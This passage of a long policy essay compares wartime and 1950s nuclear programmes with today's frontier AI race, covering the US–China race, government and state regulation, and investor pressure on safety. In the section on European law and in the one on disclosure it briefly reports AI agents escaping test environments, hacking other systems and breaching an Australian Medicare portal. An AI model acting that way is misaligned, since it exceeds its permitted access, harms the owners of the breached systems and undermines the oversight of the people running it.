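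Outsiders objected in ways that had not been possible in 1945. Marshallese representatives petitioned the United Nations in April 1954 to stop the tests or at least make them safer, and Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing. On 30 April the US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a halt because they feared the Soviets would use it to catch up, and the Castle tests continued until mid-May. The outcry helped bring about the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, but only in 1963, nine years later, when worldwide fallout had become a public issue.

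Several wartime patterns continued in peacetime. A small group of officials judged the risk, and people with no say in the decision suffered most of the harm. People could still be punished for dissent. In June 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him. Disclosure took two weeks, compared with decades for the plutonium patients, but only because of a boat that the task force hadn't noticed. Momentum was weaker in at least one case, when Graves and a colleague cancelled the test of another device, already assembled at the site, because Bravo's success had made its design obsolete.

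### The fire at Windscale

Bravo also increased the pressure on Britain. According to Daxue Sun, the American success overshadowed the British atomic bomb, and the government passed its demand for a hydrogen bomb on to the physicist William Penney's weapons team and the staff of two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England. Britain wanted the bomb for national standing as well as out of fear of attack. The encyclopaedia article *Windscale fire* quotes Penney as having once called building an atomic bomb "the discriminative test for a first-class power".

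Engineers had designed the reactors to make plutonium, but the new bomb also required tritium. Operators began making both, and engineers trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans to raise output. The reactor cores contained graphite, which stored energy as neutrons knocked its atoms out of place. Operators periodically heated the core to release this energy. In October 1957 they applied a second burst of heat too soon, with instruments that missed the hottest spots, and fuel caught fire. They found the fire on 10 October and put it out the next day with water, knowing that it might cause an explosion.

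Filters on the chimneys caught much of the radioactive dust. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them during construction, and colleagues had mocked them as a folly. Even so, the authorities had to destroy milk from 200 square miles of countryside, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*.

Penney led the inquiry, which interviewed 37 people in nine days and produced the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full text secret because he feared it would harm his efforts to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. It became public in 1988. Farmers and newspapers still knew about the fire within days, because the ban on milk could not be hidden. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the metallurgist Alan Cottrell, who later called the accident "the equivalent of a wartime battle". The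 phrase fits the staff's improvisation during the fire, but the demands that had strained the reactors came from a government at peace with its rivals.

### The missile gap

The Soviet weapons programme in the background of Bravo and Windscale was real, but the Soviet lead known as the "missile gap" did not exist. In October 1957 the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles by about 1960 and 500 a year or two later. Analysts had little evidence of what Soviet factories were building, so they based these figures on what the factories could build.

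Many people gained from the high numbers. The US Air Force wanted money for missiles and bombers, and its contractors wanted the orders. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats used the gap to attack President Eisenhower's record on defence. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because spy flights had found so few launch sites, but he could not publish the evidence without admitting to the flights.

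American satellites began returning film of Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true figure was probably nearer to four. The United States was ahead, but the Kennedy administration still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. As with the German bomb, learning that the rival was far behind did not end the effort.

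The effect of the false estimates on safety is harder to establish. The Air Force built bases for its Atlas missile while engineers were still testing it, and fuelling accidents later destroyed several silos. But the Air Force had decided before Sputnik to build and test at the same time, so the accidents can't be blamed entirely on the estimates.

### The race with China

Is the AI race with China another missile gap? Advocates of the race argue first from national power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. He proposed that allied democracies advance quickly and deny their rivals the most important chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*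 cites both arguments.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei's case is strongest if AI systems can take over AI research. A lead of a few months might then grow into one that no rival could close, and an authoritarian government that had it could make its own rule permanent. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would let American developers slow down for safety when the work became most dangerous. Like Frisch and Peierls's argument in 1940, theirs requires only a possible rival, so doubts about China's plans don't fully answer it.

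*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that the country must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not fully match people's own. He was openly accepting a known hazard in peacetime, as governments habitually do in wartime.

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl criticised the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one winner. Kahl does not deny that the United States and China are rivals, but he separates the contest for the best models from those over computing power, technology exports and AI in robots, factories and weapons. American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%, yet he thinks Chinese firms could still lead in cheap products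 and machinery. Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson add that a leader's discoveries quickly reach its competitors. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but the release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival four months later. Moving faster may therefore speed up the competitor too. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

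These points are strong objections to the promise of lasting dominance in ordinary commercial or military competition. They are weaker objections to Aschenbrenner, because two months might be enough if AI systems were improving themselves quickly. Arbel and Tokson reply that research usually brings diminishing returns, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would let others catch up. They may be right, but the history of slower technologies isn't enough to establish that.

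Some of those who warn about competition from China stand to benefit from the warnings. Transformer reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a 2024 California bill to require safety tests would let China take the lead. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres.

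People can profit from a true warning, so China's actions are a better test of the warning than the motives of those who give it. China's main national AI plan does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Transformer also found no concerted government effort to pool computing power, which a large state AGI project would need. However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, and the latest five-year plan includes a cautious line about exploring it.

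The comparison with the missile gap is therefore only partly right. The Soviets had hardly any missiles, whereas Chinese models exist and anyone can compare them with American ones. The intentions of China's leaders and the value of being first are uncertain, and satellite images can't settle either question. A mistaken belief could still affect safety. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race either puts real pressure on AI companies or gives them a convenient excuse. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between superpowers and one between a handful of companies. The companies would still compete with each other if China dropped out.

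### Talks between the two governments

Rivals at peace can also negotiate, an option the Allies did not have with Germany. In spring 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and China were considering official talks on AI, led by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. Bessent had just written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard, so Transformer took the report as a sign that attitudes might be changing. In June Ferguson still saw little sign of an agreement on AI arms control.

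Talk of a race can hinder negotiation. The Trump administration published its AI plan during a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

The absence of a declared war seems to remove little of the urgency. Officials hurried in the 1950s because of a real Soviet bomb, national prestige and missiles that mostly did not exist, and American officials now describe China in similar terms. But peace does change which emergency powers a government can use, and it leaves more room for scrutiny and diplomacy. In the 1950s, Japanese scientists were free to study the ash from the Bravo test and Nehru was free to demand a halt, although these freedoms did more to expose harm than to prevent it. Today, peace allows Washington and Beijing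 to talk.

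## Contracts and laws: what governments could order then and now

Private companies built and ran most of the wartime bomb complex under contract to the Army. The usual contrast between a government project and private firms is therefore less useful than comparing what the government could order those companies to do, and promise them in return, with what governments can order AI companies to do now.

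### DuPont's terms

In autumn 1942 General Groves asked DuPont, a Delaware chemical and explosives company, to build and run the plants that would make plutonium. DuPont's executives were reluctant because nobody at the company had worked with nuclear physics, and the engineers they sent to Chicago thought the odds of regular production by 1945 were poor. The Nuclear Museum quotes Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, as later calling the conceivable losses "just appalling". Groves told the executives that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer.

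DuPont accepted the work in December. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history by the US Energy Department, the government agreed to pay all the company's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, and the government would keep any patents. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders didn't want to be accused of profiteering again. The government also gave DuPont an indemnity against any losses or liabilities from the work. President Roosevelt initialled a letter approving this, according to a passage from Groves's memoir in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*.

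In September 1943 the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago, whose physicists supplied the science, drew up an unusually frank joint account of the risks, the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. Each of the three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, would need about 30,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. If the flow stopped for a few seconds and the control rods also failed, the remaining water would start to boil within three seconds. A steam explosion might break the reactor open, or the uranium might catch fire and give off radioactive smoke that could kill people over a wide area. Early tests suggested that the reaction would slow as the uranium heated, which would prevent the worst outcome, but the physicists were not certain.

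DuPont's engineers would normally have gone from the laboratory to a pilot plant and then to a single full-sized unit, but the government wanted the whole plant at once. The engineers built a small trial plant but could learn little from it, because they had to design the main one at the same time. The three parties went ahead even though they acknowledged that no precautions would guarantee safety.

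This is a clear case of leaders accepting a known hazard. DuPont and the University of Chicago also limited their own responsibility. DuPont promised to work as safely as its judgement allowed, but would not take responsibility for the results. The university reviewed DuPont's technical decisions and guaranteed nothing. Responsibility therefore fell to the government, which was in the greatest hurry of the three.

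Distance was the main protection for the public. The planners wanted no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles of the operating area, and they put the reactors six or seven miles apart, although this slowed the work and raised the cost. The government could acquire so much land because it had war powers. In early 1943 officials told about 1,500 residents that the government had acquired their land, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. Much of the burden of keeping the reactors away from other people therefore fell on these residents.

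### The extra tubes

Engineers at Hanford also added a margin when others wanted speed. Each reactor was a graphite block with aluminium tubes running through it that held the uranium and carried the cooling water. The Chicago physicist Eugene Wigner designed the reactor with 1,500 tubes. DuPont built it with 2,004, according to OSTI's *Reactor Operations*.

Operators started the first reactor in September 1944. Within hours its power began to fall, and it shut itself down, later recovered, then shut down again. The physicist John Wheeler, who was working with DuPont, inferred from the timing that one substance was decaying into another that absorbed neutrons. He recalled looking at a wall chart of atomic nuclei and finding that iodine and xenon fitted perfectly. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135. The xenon captures the neutrons that keep the reaction going.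 Once the reaction stops, the xenon decays and the reactor can start again.

Nobody had expected xenon-135 to absorb neutrons so strongly. Physicists use a unit called the barn to measure how readily a nucleus captures neutrons. Babcock, a DuPont chemist, said in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)* that Wheeler had calculated that the reactor could tolerate a by-product of up to about 150,000 barns. The highest value then known was about 50,000, but xenon-135 has about 3.5 million. The operators overcame the absorption by loading uranium into the spare tubes. Bankoff (2004) recalled in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that the power levelled out with about 1,950 tubes in use.

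Participants' recollections are more mixed than the popular version, in which DuPont's cautious engineers overruled impatient physicists. Atomic Archive gives the popular version and notes that some scientists had complained that the company was too cautious. Bankoff, who worked on the Hanford reactor, credited DuPont's head of design, Hood Worthington, with applying the chemical engineer's usual margin of one third. The Chicago physicist Alvin Weinberg replied that Wigner had settled on 1,500 tubes because uranium was scarce, and that much more was available by the time DuPont joined. In *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, Weinberg (2004) also said he had heard that Fermi was the first to suggest 2,004 tubes and that George Graves, a DuPont engineer, made the decision.

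Graves himself thought the story was partly mythology. In the Nuclear Museum's *George Graves's Interview*, he explained that the Chicago group had asked for extra tubes in a late design change. DuPont made the change but insisted on keeping a 10% reserve in the reactor's ability to sustain the reaction. Babcock remembered that he and Graves had to tell the manufacturing director that the smaller reactor would probably not reach full power. The shielding blocks were about to leave for Hanford, and the managers accepted some delay to change them.

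These accounts date from decades later and disagree about who deserves the credit, but they do support the claim that DuPont's engineers could insist on a reserve during a wartime emergency, even though it took extra time. One reason is that DuPont had demanded full control of design and construction before taking the job. The doctors at Trinity, by contrast, asked to wait for better weather but could not force a delay.

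But the spare tubes protected the supply of plutonium. A reactor that shuts itself down delays production without endangering people nearby, so the safety margin helped keep the project on schedule. It is weaker evidence of whether a contractor would accept delay purely for the benefit of outsiders. The delay also cost DuPont almost nothing because the government was paying, whereas an AI company that holds back a model to test it further pays for the computing and loses sales.

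DuPont could also leave. Its executives asked to be replaced in September 1945 and gave up Hanford a year later, despite a plea from the secretary of war. When the government wanted new reactors in 1950, the company insisted on a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required them. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont took the hydrogen bomb work on the same terms as before, with all costs paid and a fee of one dollar.

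### The Price-Anderson Act

Commercial nuclear power raised the same liability problem in peacetime. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, but insurers would cover only about $60 million for each plant. A 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory study estimated that a worst-case accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Like DuPont's leaders in 1942, manufacturers did not want to risk their entire companies on a hazard that nobody could measure.

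Congress answered with the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957. Reactor operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get. The government promised up to $500 million more for each accident, and the law capped total claims at the combined amount, $560 million. Critics have long called this a subsidy that weakens the incentive to be careful. Defenders reply that without it the industry would not have existed, and people harmed in an accident would collect very little from a bankrupt operator.

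In 1975 Congress began to replace government money for nuclear accident claims with a pool funded by reactor owners. If an accident exhausts the operator's own insurance, the owners of all large reactors must contribute. This gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants.

To get the indemnity, an operator needed a licence. The AEC was a compromised regulator, because until the mid-1970s it also had to promote nuclear power, but it could inspect the plant and stop the reactor by suspending the licence. AI companies in the United States don't need a federal licence to train or release a model, and the government has made no general promise to pay for harm their models cause.

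### Who could stop the bomb project

In 1943 Roosevelt could start or end the bomb project, and hardly anyone outside it could inspect it. A few officers controlled the money. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy for the production sites, recalled that he could approve contracts of up to $5 million and that Groves approved anything larger (*General Kenneth Nichols's Interview Part 3*, Voices of the Manhattan Project). They did not put this rule in writing until 1944.

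Congress did not act as a check on the project. In June 1943 a Senate committee on war spending, led by Harry Truman, began asking about Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to leave it alone, and Truman did. The workforce could not raise an alarm either, because engineers and supervisors knew what they had to do but not why, and construction workers did not know what they were building. The parties to the 1943 memorandum conceded that secrecy had reduced the quality of the work.

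Under a 1940 law, the president could also order a company to produce war materials and take over its plant if it refused. Groves never needed to use this power against DuPont, but it was part of the background to his appeals to patriotism.

### What Washington can order now

A president still has some power over industry without a declared war. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. But when Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. That ruling would be a legal obstacle for a president who tried to take over an AI company today.

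The government has used its buying power instead. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of defence work.

Courts have split over the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version, under a separate law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other version by two votes to one. The majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained that November in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported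 in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

This dispute complicates the idea that government control would make AI safer. Anthropic wanted limits on use and the government punished it for asking, much as the AEC had punished Oppenheimer for opposing the hydrogen bomb. But Anthropic could argue in open court, and it won once, whereas Rotblat was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos.

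Federal policy on AI safety is mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework under which officials review frontier models before release, but the government didn't publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged President Trump to publish it, objecting that the process gave the government priority access to models in secret. As in the bomb project, a small circle was reviewing the risks under rules that outsiders could not see, but companies could decline to take part.

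Then, on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) listed the accord's four layers as controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary.

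In a November paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop models, and predicts that it will not slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The independent audits, which Hanford and Los Alamos did not have, could still matter because an auditor who finds a serious problem creates a record that a court or journalist might later obtain. But a company that ignores the auditor breaks only a "morally binding" promise. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

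A federal body called the Super Intelligence Force first met in October 2026. It commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and asked the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up a way to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). So the federal government was still working out how it would learn about accidents.

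### The bills before Congress

Congress could change this, but so far it hasn't. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer described three major proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
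- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

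Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act's limit on growth comes closest to giving the government control over how fast companies move. The MONITOR Act's approval rule would work more like a reactor licence, since it could delay a release but would let a company keep training. Amodei has published his own plan with some similar elements. None of the three bills is law, and any that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

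AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI legislation, describes a White House plan to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Like the three bills, it would need Congress to act. The bills, by contrast, would leave stronger state laws in place, so the choice between the two approaches could decide whether AI companies answer to more authorities or fewer.

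### State and European law

For now, the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing the tests and safeguards they will apply to their models. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It will also require frameworks and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*.

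A fine of that size is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the New York law covers, and the publicity may hurt more than the fine. Once a company publishes a framework, state officials, customers and its own staff can also hold the company to it. No one had anything similar at Hanford.

Illinois has gone further on inspection. Its SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028. Some companies have already let outside evaluators work inside them by agreement.

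The European Union has the strongest powers of any of these governments. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web set these out that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

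The law may soon face its first real test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within weeks. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which would put this kind of testing out of the Commission's reach. If they are right, Europe's regulators can act against a finished product but not against the hazardous work that precedes it, and most of the wartime dangers arose during such work.

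### Disclosure and liability

The sharpest legal difference between the two periods is how soon people must learn of a danger. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine to test methods of detecting Soviet plants. People living downwind learned of the release in 1986, after the government declassified thousands of pages of records. The patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium waited about three decades to learn what had been done to them.

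These deadlines have limits. The reports go to officials, who need not publish them. California's definition mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so it excludes many lesser failures. The deadlines also bind companies only where the laws apply. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That three-month delay is still far shorter than 37 years, and a company can't classify an incident to keep it secret.

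AI companies also lack the indemnity that protected Hanford's contractors. People who had lived near Hanford began suing DuPont and later contractors in 1990. Because of the indemnity, the federal government paid for the companies' defence, and the last claims were not settled until 2015. Hashim and Irwin reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

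Lawsuits of this kind give companies a reason to prevent the harms that often reach court. They deter catastrophes less, because a company can't pay more than it has. Bankruptcy then limits compensation as the cap in the Price-Anderson Act does, but without an insurance fund to pay victims. DuPont's engineers kept their reserve even though the government had promised to cover any losses, which suggests that companies also have reasons other than liability to be careful.

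### One authority or several

Overall, AI companies face more outside scrutiny than the Manhattan Project did. They can be sued, European officials can demand to evaluate their models, and reporters can publish what employees tell them. Groves faced almost none of these checks. They apply most directly to narrow review and late disclosure, two wartime patterns that depended heavily on secrecy.

Governments have much less control over the pace of AI development than Roosevelt or Truman had over the Manhattan Project, which either president could have ended with one order. No official today could halt all the frontier AI companies. The European Commission can keep a model off the European market but cannot stop anyone from training it in California. California can fine a company but has no authority over developers in China. If one government stopped its own companies, companies elsewhere could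 continue, and anyone who had already downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, could keep running it.

Neither president used his authority to stop the bomb project, and no order to stop came after Germany's defeat. The order would have had to come from the person who most wanted the bomb. Several authorities with different interests are more likely to include one that objects. In 1943, if any of them had known enough to object, the objection could have reached a man able to stop the whole project. In December 2026 the objectors are better informed, but each can stop only part of the work.

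## Company accounts and studies of firms: investor pressure and safety

The government paid the whole cost of the bomb project, which never had to make a profit. Frontier AI companies have to keep persuading investors and lenders to fund their expansion, and that need could hurry them the way fear of Germany hurried the physicists in Chicago. Company accounts give a good idea of how strong the need is, but not of how it affects safety, so most of the evidence on that effect comes from other industries.

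### How investor pressure works

A frontier AI company spends heavily on data centres and months of training before it can sell access to a new model. Investors help cover these costs because they expect the company to grow, so executives have to keep showing growth or accept worse terms the next time they raise money. If executives agree to a safety team's request for two more months of testing, they give up two months of sales from the new model and have less to show investors.

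Fixed commitments make delaying a model's release more expensive. Companies sign contracts for chips, buildings and electricity years ahead, and must pay whether the model is on sale or still in testing. Debt has a similar effect, since lenders expect interest on set dates and often gain some control over a company that breaks its loan terms.

Even a company with plenty of cash can face pressure from its valuation, the price investors put on the whole business. That price depends on the profits they expect years from now, so slightly slower growth can lower it a lot. AI companies pay employees partly in shares, so an engineer who argues for postponing a launch may be arguing against the financial interests of everyone else in the meeting.

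Limited liability weakens shareholders' incentive to press for safety, because they can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does. Suppose a company with assets of $100 billion and no debt can gain $10 billion by releasing a model now, but there is a 5% chance that the model will cause $1 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company. The shareholders gain $4.5 billion on average (95% of $10 billion, minus 5% of $100 billion). Society loses $40.5 billion on average, because the expected damage is $50 billion. If lenders had supplied $90 billion of the assets, the shareholders would have only $10 billion to lose, and their average gain would rise to $9 billion.

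This example covers only money. A shareholder who might die in the disaster has another reason to object, so limited liability distorts decisions most when the disaster would harm other people.

### Losing a market and losing a war

The wartime scientists feared that coming second could mean conquest by Nazi Germany, whereas a company that comes second loses customers and some of its value but may still do very well. OpenAI earned much less than Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, yet it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

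Companies can also recover from commercial losses. OpenAI regained ground that quarter with new models and lower prices, while Anthropic's growth slowed. Even after a bankruptcy, creditors can sell the company's models and its staff can work elsewhere. The exception would be a market in which the first company to build self-improving AI takes everything. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's investor prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors. If Anthropic's executives believe this, they may see coming second more as a lasting defeat than as a bad year.

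Fear of defeat was also more widely shared than investor pressure is. Many of the physicists had fled the Nazis, and even the ranchers downwind of the Trinity test had an interest in winning the war. Investor pressure falls mainly on founders, staff, shareholders and lenders. Most people a dangerous model could harm would gain little from its early release.

Finally, investor pressure, unlike a war, has no obvious end, although the bomb project kept its pace after Germany's defeat. Profits reduce a company's need for cash, but investors then expect higher profits. If a company goes bankrupt, the pressure on it ends, but its customers move to its competitors. A rule that slowed every competitor equally would be the closest equivalent to an armistice. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, but will slow down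 only if the whole industry does.

### Injuries at firms short of money

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the finances of the companies that owned the workplaces. When a company's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher, its workers had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to make them miss a day of work. Injuries were unrelated to debt in the same year or in later years, which makes it less likely that the accidents had caused the borrowing.

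Debt and injuries could still have a common cause. Heavy machinery, for example, is both dangerous and easy to borrow against. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. Each event affected only some companies, so Cohn and Wardlaw could compare how injuries changed at similar workplaces in the affected and unaffected groups. They estimated that raising cash flow by one standard deviation would cut injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. Each event affected different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

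Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety, a trade magazine, that companies with cash problems tend to pay their debts at the expense of "softer claims" whose value is hard to measure or slow to appear. Safety spending fits this description because managers rarely learn which accidents it prevented. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, American investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

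Cohn and Wardlaw cite earlier work that disagrees with theirs, in which Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. But its sample was small, and inspectors can miss the safety cuts that lead to injuries. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports Cohn and Wardlaw. It found that after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control, safety for ordinary workers got worse.

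Solvent companies can also compromise safety. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel (2017) compared companies' injury rates with how their earnings measured up to stock market analysts' forecasts. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, companies that barely met or slightly beat the forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed them badly or beat them comfortably. A shortage of money can't explain this, because the companies that missed badly were presumably worse off. More likely, managers who could just reach the target raised workloads and cut spending to do so.

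In a later paper, *Private Equity and Workplace Safety* (2017), Cohn, Wardlaw and Nicole Nestoriak found that injuries fell after private equity firms bought companies. They argue that leaving the stock market relieved managers of short-term pressure. Buyouts usually add debt, so in these companies that relief may have affected safety more than the added debt did.

Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found more accidents and incidents at the less profitable ones, particularly the smaller carriers. This was true even though everyone hears about a crash and regulators can ground a carrier, which might be expected to make airlines do better than other firms. Cohn and Wardlaw also mention a study of airlines by Dionne and colleagues, in which debt affected accidents only at carriers whose debts exceeded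 their assets. We would expect this under limited liability, since the owners of such a carrier have little left to lose.

### Racing for credit

People also rush when there is no investor to satisfy. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and get credit mainly for publishing first. The field is unusually well suited to studying how competition affects quality because its shared database has objective quality scores for every structure. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. The more promising proteins attracted more competitors, and the scientists working on them finished faster and produced worse structures.

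The rush was weaker among scientists at publicly funded centres, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This supports the view that competition caused the lower quality, since difficult proteins should have been just as difficult for them. In a separate paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received about a fifth fewer citations. The advantage of publishing first was therefore modest, but it was apparently enough to affect the quality of the work.

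Of these studies, Hill and Stein's looks most like the race between AI companies, because it concerns how long people keep checking their work before releasing it. But they measured the quality of protein structures, not danger, and although a flawed structure misleads other researchers, they can correct it later.

### Where profit did not harm safety

Nuclear power is the best counterexample to the claim that investor pressure weakens safety. As American states deregulated their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that could keep what they earned. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Catherine Hausman (2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales, using records of unplanned shutdowns,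 fires and workers' radiation doses. Safety at the sold reactors did not get worse, and it improved on some measures, while the reactors produced more electricity.

A nuclear reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owners have a financial reason to maintain it carefully. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that output rose by about 10% after deregulation, mainly because outages became shorter. Federal inspectors work at every plant, and owners share accident costs through a common pool, which gives them an interest in one another's safety.

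Meltdowns are too rare to compare their numbers before and after a sale, so Hausman had to rely on smaller events that might warn of one. Her results are therefore strong evidence about everyday care but weaker evidence about preparation for a catastrophe, a gap that also matters for AI.

Investors also penalize some accidents directly. Cohn and Wardlaw found that each standard deviation increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower company value, though they could not rule out other explanations. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) estimated that airlines lost an average of only about 1% of their market value after a fatal crash. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) found in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* that share prices fell after crashes that were the airline's fault but not after others, and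 that higher insurance premiums explained part of the fall.

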